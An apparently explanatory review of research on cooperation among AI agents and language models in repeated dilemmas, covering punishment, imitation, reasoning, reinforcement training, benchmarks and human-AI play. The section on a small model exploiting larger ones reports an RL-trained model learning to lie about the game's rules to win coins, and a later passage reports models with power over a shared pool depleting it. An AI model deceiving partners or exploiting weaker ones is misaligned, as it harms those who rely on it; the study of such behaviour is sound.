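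The same mechanism would enforce a harmful rule just as well, because the agents punish whatever carries a mark and cannot tell which rules matter. Children also copy pointless details of what adults do and object when others leave them out. An agent's skill at enforcing norms is therefore no evidence that the norms are good.

### Who pays for punishment?

The punishers in this experiment made a net gain only because the researchers rewarded them for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that punishment would evolve by itself.

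Punishment benefits other agents, but the punisher pays for it. Suppose helping costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, and any agent can pay 1 to fine A 3 for refusing to help. If A can expect the fine every time, refusing saves it 1 and costs it 3, so A should learn to help. Its next ten partners then gain 30 in total. But the agent that paid for the fine will probably never meet A again, so it would have done better to let another agent pay. Every agent has the same reason to leave punishment to others, so the group faces a second social dilemma. Punishing agents that fail to punish doesn't solve this, because some agent has to pay for that punishment too.

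One solution is to give agents a built-in inclination to punish what others punish. Köster and colleagues cite an argument by Henrich and Boyd that even a small such tendency could be enough if agents who fail to punish are themselves likely to suffer for it. Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) built such agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*. Each agent observes every punishment in the group and trains a classifier, a network that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. It also receives an internal reward for punishing in line with the group. Shared norms emerged without anyone specifying them. The designers still supplied the motive to punish even when it left the punisher worse off, so the agents learned only what to punish. Agents that follow the group can also settle on a norm that benefits nobody.

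Stern Judging removes much of the burden of punishing, because agents punish bad partners by refusing them, and an agent gains by doing so. The work of watching, judging and reporting remains. In the experiments, a central program does this work for free, or agents can send reports for free. Outside the experiments, somebody would have to do the watching, and might prefer to leave it to others.

### Copying skills and copying cooperation

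Imitation could spread cooperation to agents that haven't discovered it themselves, but learners don't automatically imitate. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse and colleagues (2021) trained agents to visit several goals in a hidden order on a grid shared with experts that knew the order. Standard RL agents mostly failed to make use of the experts.

Agents learned to take cues from experts once Ndousse and colleagues made two changes. The researchers penalised visits in the wrong order, so that agents searching alone lost reward, and gave the agents the extra task of predicting what they would see next. The agents could then take cues from experts in unfamiliar environments too. When some of their training was solitary, they kept what they had learned after the experts were gone, and outperformed agents that had always trained alone.

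DeepMind researchers extended this to three-dimensional worlds in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand and colleagues, 2023). Their agents could watch a human player follow an unfamiliar route and reproduce it after the human had left, though they were trained without human data. Their method included a memory, a training task that directed the agent's attention to the other player, worlds that varied more as the agent improved, and an expert that repeatedly disappeared, so that the agent had to remember the route instead of always following.

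The navigation tests are good demonstrations of learning skills from others. They don't test whether an agent can learn concern for others, because following the expert was in the agent's own interest from the start and the expert gave up nothing by being followed. A comparable test of concern would use an expert that gives something up to help a third party, then remove the expert and see whether the learner still helps when it gets nothing in return.

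Imitation can also spread defection. In a group where half the agents always help and half never do, helpers earn an average of 0.5 per round in the donation game and defectors earn 1.5, so agents that copy the highest earners will copy the defectors. Imitating high earners spreads cooperation only if cooperators earn more than defectors, which in a mixed group requires agents to help mainly those who help others.

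Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models could meet this requirement in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve copies of one model each wrote a strategy in words and then played a donor game, in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how their recipient had recently treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The models' weights didn't change, so the agents could pass on what they had learned only through text.

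The results depended heavily on the model. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became far more generous and ended with the highest average scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash did less well and GPT-4o did worst. When donors could also spend their own resources to take some away from a recipient, only the Claude groups used this to raise their scores further. Results also varied between runs of the same model, which suggests that the first generation's strategies had a lasting effect. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

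The Claude groups passed on and improved a way of cooperating, even though selection within each group could have favoured agents that took without giving. But all these models had already learned from human writing, which contains plenty of advice about reciprocity, so the experiment doesn't show that cooperation can arise without such learning. Wealth also determined which strategies survived, so an agent that gave only when others would hear of it could do at least as well as one that gave out of concern for the recipient.

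## Are language models already cooperative, and what does further training do to them?

An untrained agent in the donation game helps or refuses at random, whatever its partner did. A language model, by contrast, can play a sensible reciprocal strategy without having practised the game, because it has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. That writing includes stories about betrayal, advice on when to forgive, and explanations of tit-for-tat.

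Developers then train the model further, and not all of this training favours cooperation. In *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for the AI company Softmax, Agarwal (2026) contrasts two kinds. In one, people or other models rate answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely, which favours the manner of a helpful and honest assistant. In the other, the model practises mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which rewards looking past a problem's wording to its formal structure.

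Agarwal's example is a poll that spread online, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is therefore safe whatever the others choose. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while models that reasoned at length more often chose red. The comparison is informal, and Agarwal warns that small changes in wording change the answers. Still, it suggests the testable hypothesis that models get a habit of cooperating from training on text and training as assistants, and that training in formal reasoning weakens it.

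### How models play repeated dilemmas

Reciprocity learned from text was brittle in earlier models. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play with each other and with simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 did well in prisoner's dilemmas, but if its partner defected once, it defected in every later round, much like the grim trigger strategy. Its behaviour changed when the researchers told it more about the partner or asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing.

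Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most with an announced length of ten rounds. Cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas.

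These overall rates depend on the partners, some of which always defected, so how each model responded to its partner's last move is more informative. The last column below is the difference between the two percentages, a rough estimate of r, the amount by which a partner's help raises the chance of help in return.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Approximate r |
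|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.75 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| **GPT-5 Mini** | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

In the donation game with d at 0.9, r must exceed 0.37 for helping to benefit the helper. If these figures carried over, a self-interested partner would learn to help the first four models and refuse the last three. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat. Affonso argues that its occasional forgiveness prevents permanent retaliation, but at 4.5% per round, it would take about 22 rounds on average to restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which is longer than the game lasts.

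The last round is a harder test because nobody can return a favour or punish a defection after it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. To Affonso, Claude's pattern looks like cooperation valued for its own sake, though the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end. It could also be habit, since a simple tit-for-tat program also cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before.

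A model's successor may behave differently. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Size may be part of the reason, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso plausibly attributes most of the differences to the developers' training methods, but comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of one stage of training. In addition, the leading models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, while the smaller ones also played each other.

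The prompt also affects cooperation. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs but let the models talk and didn't tell them when the game would end. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15.

The prompt's description of a partner can change even a model's last move. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The prompt described each partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, and a picture of a face showed the partner's reaction to each round. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative, although Gemini 3 Pro never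 cooperated in the last rounds of Affonso's games.

Over the whole game, the three models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. Extortion makes cooperation the partner's best response, so in a long game the models would have earned more by giving in. Their written explanations often mention tit-for-tat, which suggests that they were answering frequent defections and had not necessarily recognised the extortion. (A model's explanation may not match what actually produced its choice.)

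### When models remember more

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) went beyond games of ten or twenty rounds and had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. They tested seven open models on four games and varied how many past rounds a model could see, from none to 80. They instructed the models to maximise their long-run payoff.

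Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game in which helping costs 100 points and gives the partner 200, with 100 added to every payoff. In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant also gains 2 and the higher claimant loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth game is a trust game in which both players choose at once.

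Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. It held up best in the prisoner's dilemma. When the models answered without written reasoning, cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99% with one remembered round to 25% with 80, while the other six models stayed at 96% or above whenever they could see at least one round. Cooperation was harder to sustain in the public goods game, where a player cannot punish one free rider without also hurting the third player. With written reasoning, the larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 4% when it saw 80.

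A longer record gives a model more old defections to react to. Suppose a partner defects by accident in 1% of rounds, and an agent refuses to help as long as it can see any defection. The chance that the record contains an accident is 2% with two visible rounds and 55% with 80. The partner then sees these refusals, and both can get stuck refusing to help each other.

To test whether the amount of text was causing the drop in cooperation, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the record's content mattered more than its length. When agents that saw 80 rounds played agents that saw only two, those with the longer record defected more, by 28 percentage points in one model. Any reciprocating agent would cooperate more if its history were rewritten to show a kinder partner. The problem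 is that these models kept reacting to old defections even when forgiving them would have brought a higher payoff.

The same work shows that a single cooperation rate describes a model poorly. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all or nearly all rounds of this prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see any history. In Affonso's games, it cooperated less after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Affonso announced a ten-round limit and told the model nothing about long-run payoffs, so the model had quite different reasons to cooperate in the two experiments.

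### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Models built to reason step by step can cooperate less than models that answer directly, according to two 2025 studies cited by Liu and colleagues: *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* by Li and Shirado, and *Corrupted by reasoning* by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The models in such comparisons can also differ in other ways that may affect how much they cooperate.

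The tables in *The Memory Curse* avoid this problem, because the same seven models played with and without written reasoning. When the models saw no history in the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in 97% of rounds on average without reasoning and in 43% with it. When they saw one past round, both averages were nearly 100%. Reasoning therefore mostly removed help that a partner with no memory could not have repaid. (The prompt still told the models that their choices would be visible to the partner, so they had some grounds for helping anyway.)

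With longer histories, reasoning also reduced help that a partner could have repaid. These are the seven models' average cooperation rates with two visible rounds and with 80:

| Game | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 98% → 87% | 100% → 89% |
| **Public goods** | 78% → 51% | 75% → 56% |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 74% → 39% | 64% → 57% |
| **Trust game** | 58% → 23% | 62% → 40% |

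When models could see two past rounds, reasoning raised cooperation in two games and lowered it slightly in the other two. As the visible history grew longer, cooperation fell more with reasoning than without it in all four games. Liu and colleagues suggest that models spend part of their reasoning listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

The averages combine very different results. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated more with reasoning, 53% of the time compared with 0% without it. However, Gemma without reasoning cooperated 79% of the time in that game when three rounds were visible, but never when two or five were. Those runs may have differed in some way besides the number of visible rounds.

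A 2026 comparison of older and newer models by de Melo and colleagues is more favourable to reasoning. It included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is a player's best choice whatever the partner does. The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, often because they tried to match an uncooperative partner. The three newer reasoning models cooperated every time. Some of the older models' defections were therefore misunderstandings of the game.

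The two generations also differ in size, data and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the amount of thinking, the newer models still did better at the harmony game than the older ones. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones mostly did not.

Reasoning seems to make a model's choices depend more on the incentives and on its partner's record, which fits the evidence better than the broader claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Models that reason therefore keep cooperating with generous partners and cooperate easily in harmony games, where cooperating is in each player's own interest. They also give less unconditional help, are more likely to defect in the last round, and can prolong mutual defection when the record is full of old defections.

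### What ordinary reinforcement learning erases

None of these experiments changed the models' weights during play. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own scores in three games against copies of themselves. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that scored above the average. Each agent was a naive learner, though its pretraining text had included a great deal about cooperation.

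The first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B, so that the models could not simply recall the textbook answer. In the second game, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking. Each player valued each kind of item at 1 or 10, and both knew all the values. Each then stated how much it wanted. If they asked for more than was available, they split the items in proportion to their requests.

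Piche and colleagues designed the third game, Trust-and-Split, to make communication matter. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins. Before the next round, they see each other's hands and requests, which reveals any lie.

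Suppose A has the winning hand. If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which is worth 50 points to A and 5 to B. If B asks for none, A gets all ten, worth 100 points, so B gives up 5 points to let A gain 50. Since each player has the winning hand half the time, two players who always ask for none when they have the losing hand average 50 points per round, while two who always ask for all ten average 27.5.

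That makes helping much more efficient than in the donation game, where the partner gains only 3 for each 1 the helper loses. Even so, every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above the greedy score and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before falling into it, while Llama and Gemma went straight to greedy play.

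In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents truthfully told each other which hands they had, then both asked for every coin. Training had kept the communication but removed the restraint that made it useful, and the agents ignored what each other's messages implied.

A likely explanation is that a model that is merely nice has an r close to 0, so a partner that learns from its own reward earns more by exploiting it. Reading about fairness protects cooperation only if the model also responds strongly to how its partner behaves. A model as responsive as Claude Opus 4.6 would give a learning partner more reason to keep cooperating. The trained models had about 4 to 8 billion weights, and the result may not carry over to much larger ones.

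### A small model learns to cheat larger ones

A learner can also exploit a capable model whose weights stay fixed. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own score in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their scores kept growing.

One of the small model's tricks was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking it. The small model could gain at most 10 points from the lie, while its partner lost up to 100.

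The same training produced a similar result against GPT-5 Nano after about 150 steps, though in a single run. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that rarely cooperates in one game can still be deceived in another. Low reasoning effort probably contributed in both cases. Reasoning may make models less inclined to give, but they also need it to detect lies about the rules.

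### What targeted training restores

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, the method that makes an agent favour actions good for its partner when its own recent results have been good. They also had the model play half its games against earlier versions of itself. For comparison, they trained other agents on the sum of both players' rewards. These are the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split, where full cooperation is worth 50 to each player:

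| First agent | Second agent | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Summed rewards** | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Summed rewards** | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

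Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated best with each other but lost badly to greedy agents. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated somewhat less with each other but were much better protected against greedy agents. They also took more than an equal share from agents that always cooperated, so they had not simply learned to be fair.

The results in the other two games were similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators, and lost only the first round to constant defectors. When dividing items without talking, they scored about 110 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games, where a model must first work out what counts as a defection.

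In the most important test, Piche and colleagues fixed the weights of the Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new agent against them to maximize its own score, as they had trained the agent that cheated GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent learned to cooperate because greedy play no longer raised its score. Reciprocity of this kind can therefore teach a selfish partner to cooperate even after the reciprocating agent has stopped learning.

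The training is still unreliable. Two of eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, as did two of eight in the division game without messages. With the same settings, another model, Olmo 3 7B, produced malformed output in all three runs. Because training requires the partner's rewards, a company could more easily use the method with copies of its own model than with a competitor's model.

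Liu and colleagues restored cooperation without any reward. They collected written reasoning from the public goods game, kept only examples that considered long-term consequences, and trained Mistral 7B to imitate them. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Its cooperation also rose in three games not used in training, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game.

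The transfer is impressive, but it's unclear what Mistral learned. The researchers selected examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, yet 98% of them ended in cooperation. Mistral may have learned to think further ahead, or to cooperate regardless of what its partner does. Copies of the same model would score nearly 100% in either case. Games against a partner that always defects would distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that considers the long run should stop helping such a partner.

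A designer can also put a moral rule directly into the reward, as Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024). They trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. One penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, and the other was the two players' combined payoff. Moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some strategies learned this way carried over to several other simple two-player games.

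The two rewards should leave a model with different weaknesses. The combined payoff adds up both players' payoffs, so it leaves the model open to exploiters. The penalty for betraying a cooperator applies only after the partner has cooperated, so the model remains free to refuse a defector. But the penalty gives the model no reason to cooperate first once both players are defecting, so it would need to learn forgiveness from some other source.

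## Does learned cooperation hold with new partners, in new games and with people?

Agents that train together can come to cooperate through habits that nobody outside their group shares, and tests within the group won't reveal this. Suppose two agents learn to help in the first round of the donation game, refuse in the second, and then help in every later round if the partner made the same two opening moves. Over ten rounds, each earns 18. Agents from a second training run might learn the same rule with the first two moves reversed, and they also earn 18 each. But if an agent from the first run meets one from the second, each earns a total of 2 over the first two rounds and nothing afterwards, because each treats the other as a defector.

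*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes this as overfitting, or learning the training examples too closely, and calls such behaviour brittle. It happens even when the agents have no conflict of interest. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, RL agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, do much worse with partners from outside their training, but language models that never trained on the game do not, perhaps because they start from conventions common in human writing. Still, everyone in Overcooked wants the same thing, so doing well there doesn't show how an agent would handle a stranger who gains by exploiting it.

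### Melting Pot

Researchers usually test a machine-learning system on examples it has not seen. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied this practice to multi-agent learning. They built 21 game worlds for two to sixteen players, where groups of agents can train freely. They then tested the trained agents in about 85 scenarios set in the same worlds, usually with players the agents had not met.

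| Test | Who is present | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident** | Mostly trained agents, with a few strangers | Whether the group's cooperation survives outsiders |
| **Visitor** | Mostly strangers, with a few trained agents | Whether an agent can pick up other agents' conventions |
| **Universalization** | Copies of a single trained agent | What happens if everyone behaves the same way |

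Leibo and colleagues point out that a maker of self-driving cars needs all three, because it can't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it. The strangers were agents the researchers had trained separately to behave in particular ways. In the game Cleanup, one of them cleaned the river only while others were cleaning.

The researchers tried three learning methods. For each, they trained one version on individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, another on rewards that the group shared. These are the average rewards per agent for one method in Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples unpicked:

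| Agents trained on | With their training group | First test with strangers | Second test with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Their own reward** | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| **Shared reward** | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

Sharing rewards quadrupled a group's earnings when its members played only with each other, but most of that advantage disappeared when strangers joined, and in one test the agents that shared rewards earned less than selfish ones. In some other games, agents with shared rewards did about as well as selfish ones in training but then dropped towards the level of random play. They had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

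Across the whole Melting Pot suite, agents trained on shared rewards did worse than selfish ones. In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random. Strangers also earned more, on average, alongside these agents than alongside selfish ones. Melting Pot's main score leaves out what the strangers earn, so it can rank an agent that helps them earn more below a selfish one.

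The top end of the scale, 1, is usually the score of an "exploiter" that trained selfishly on the test scenario itself. In Commons Harvest and Cleanup, that selfishness makes the exploiter do badly. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 means the agents outperformed the best baseline, which can be a weak one in such games. Advantage Alignment's average of 1.63 in Commons Harvest is therefore good relative to other methods, but it doesn't mean the agents were close to the best possible play.

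### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same idea to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Each agent had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, and the teams wrote only the code around it, which handled things like memory, arithmetic and instructions.

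The agents acted in five worlds described in text. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends with different tastes chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In the fifth, reality show contestants talked and then played small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Teams could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on 14 others that had new settings and characters.

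The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline called the rational agent. Results varied widely, and in one scenario the average was close to 90% of the maximum.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the baseline. The worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which is a problem for any group that relies on its members to enforce norms.

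It's hard to tell how much of this was a failure to cooperate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma sometimes produced nothing relevant, and they found in the agents' records that agents lost track of their goals as well as acting selfishly. Several teams also reported much higher scores in practice than in the final, so they may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

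More recent tests use stronger models. *M3-BENCH* (2026) covers 24 mixed-motive games and examines what models do, what they write in their reasoning and what they tell their partners. The best models can achieve better outcomes than people, but people are considerably more consistent across the three. Reasoning models in particular tend to communicate little despite thinking a lot. The GLEE Competition (2026), held in August, had agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games that people could also enter.

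Adapting to new partners in a familiar game seems easier than adapting to a new game. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. They did about as well as the best of these strategies and responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy. But their training text covers this game more than any other, so it is a poor test of how they handle new situations.

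An agent should also notice whether it will meet a partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled ones, as one would expect if they care about getting help back. Most of the models barely reacted. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions and Gemma went from 93% to 88%, while Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). The prospect of getting help back isn't the main reason these models cooperate. The reason could be something like concern, but it could equally be habit or a failure to notice the difference.

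### Playing with people

Because people won't play thousands of rounds while an algorithm learns, Crandall and colleagues (2018) looked for one that could form a cooperative relationship quickly. They compared 25 existing algorithms and chose the best, which switches between ready-made strategies according to how well each is doing. It soon cooperated with copies of itself, but it reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

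The researchers then let the players exchange messages from a fixed list before each round, and gave the algorithm a way to announce its plans and take account of its partner's. This doubled mutual cooperation both between two people and between a person and the algorithm, and the two kinds of pair cooperated at similar levels. Two copies of the algorithm did better than two people. They kept cooperating once cooperation was established and carried out the plans they announced, while many people did neither.

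These players didn't know whether their partner was a machine, and knowing can change how people play. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reviews evidence of a "machine penalty". People expect an AI to cooperate as much as a person would, but they cooperate with it less and feel less guilty about exploiting it. The penalty is clearest in single-round games without messages.

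Anwar and Georgalos then had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Most played with GPT-5.2, and the rest played with each other.

| Partner | Messages | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | None | 49% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Before the first round | 84% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Before every round | 85% |
| **Another person** | Before every round | about 77% |

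One conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in at least nine out of ten games and rarely defected first, which left little to renegotiate. By the final three games, the difference between the last two rows was no longer statistically significant. The experiment found no sign of a machine penalty, but it included no pairs of people who played without messages, so it can't show whether people would treat a silent AI worse than a silent person.

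Self-interest was a sufficient reason to cooperate in these games. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner gained 7 points immediately but would lose 13 in each later round if the partner never cooperated again, and on average four more rounds followed. People still played differently with the AI than with each other. When they could talk before every round, their most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat (40%), which nobody used with GPT-5.2. Their most common strategy with GPT-5.2 was unconditional cooperation (40%, compared with 15% with a person). Anwar and Georgalos caution that these strategies are hard to tell apart when almost nobody defects. If the difference is real, people had stopped guarding against betrayal, which was harmless with GPT-5.2 but would lose them points with a less cooperative partner.

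Larger groups give similar results. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play a repeated public goods game, and told the people that the bot was either a human or an AI. The bot's behaviour affected cooperation, but the label did not. By contrast, PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of more than 3,000 people in five two-player games, in which knowing that an AI was involved reduced trust. The results may differ because people rely on the label until they have seen how the partner behaves.

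### AI that copies its neighbours

If the AI's behaviour is what counts, a designer might choose behaviour to make people more cooperative. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three options in a simulation with no human participants. The players are 1,024 simulated individuals, each with a fixed probability of cooperating, and those that earn more leave more descendants over 10,000 generations. A university notice announcing the work's publication in the journal *npj Complexity*, *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), nevertheless claimed that AI agents "override natural human greed".

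Players meet in groups of five. Each can put 1 into a pool, which the program multiplies by m and divides equally among all five. Hintze and Adami call the multiplier r, but this report uses r for a partner's responsiveness. A player gets back m/5 from their own contribution, so they gain by contributing only if m is above 5, while the group gains whenever m is above 1. AI agents then replace a share of each player's four neighbours.

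If the AI agents always contribute, everyone gets more from the pool, but a player's own contribution still returns m/5. The threshold therefore stays at m = 5, and players evolve to defect below it. If each player controls the AI agents around it, players evolve to make those agents contribute while keeping their own money, and the threshold is still 5.

Only the third option changes it, by having the AI agents copy the player. Suppose two of the four neighbours are AI. When the player contributes, both of them contribute too, so its 1 brings back three shares of m/5, and contributing pays once m is above 5/3. In general, if a share ρ of the k neighbours copies the player, the condition is

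m ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1).

The threshold is 2.5 when a quarter of the neighbours copy, and 1 when all four do, which removes the dilemma. This works like tit-for-tat within a single round, because the AI agents make the player's return depend on what the player does.

The arithmetic is correct, but the model's assumptions favour cooperation. The AI agents copy perfectly, and only the player whose payoff the program is calculating. In a real group of two people and three AI agents, each agent would have to choose whom to copy. If each copied one of the two people at random, a contribution would bring 1.5 extra contributions on average instead of 3, and the threshold would be 2 instead of 1.25. The model also leaves out who pays for the AI agents' contributions. An owner might well switch off an AI that gave money away whenever a neighbour did. Hintze and Adami list perfect copying and the simple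 picture of human decisions among the model's limitations.

### When the partner cannot respond

If a partner can't reward or retaliate, r is 0, so d × r × b can't exceed c, however long the relationship lasts. A purely strategic reciprocator then has no reason to help that partner or to refrain from taking anything the partner can't defend.

A partner with some power to help can still be too weak to be worth helping. Suppose B returns every favour, but its help is worth only 1 to A instead of 3. At d = 0.9, A gets back 0.9 for each 1 it gives up, so it does better to ignore B. An agent that has cooperated reliably for years may therefore stop without any change in its character, because it has grown stronger or found other ways to get what its partner used to provide.

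Economists use two games to test whether a player gives strategically. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept. A purely strategic player offers something in the first game and nothing in the second. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten language models and found that only five offered more when the recipient could refuse. Four models were consistently more generous than people. The five that did not offer more didn't behave like strategic reciprocators, though some may have failed to consider that the recipient could refuse.

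*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one agent power over three others. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what is left. Ordinary agents can take at most $30 per round. A "boss" has the same limit but sees what the others took before it chooses. A "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. The table shows the share of five runs that lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models.

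| Model | All equal | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| **o3** | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 40% | 0% | 0% |

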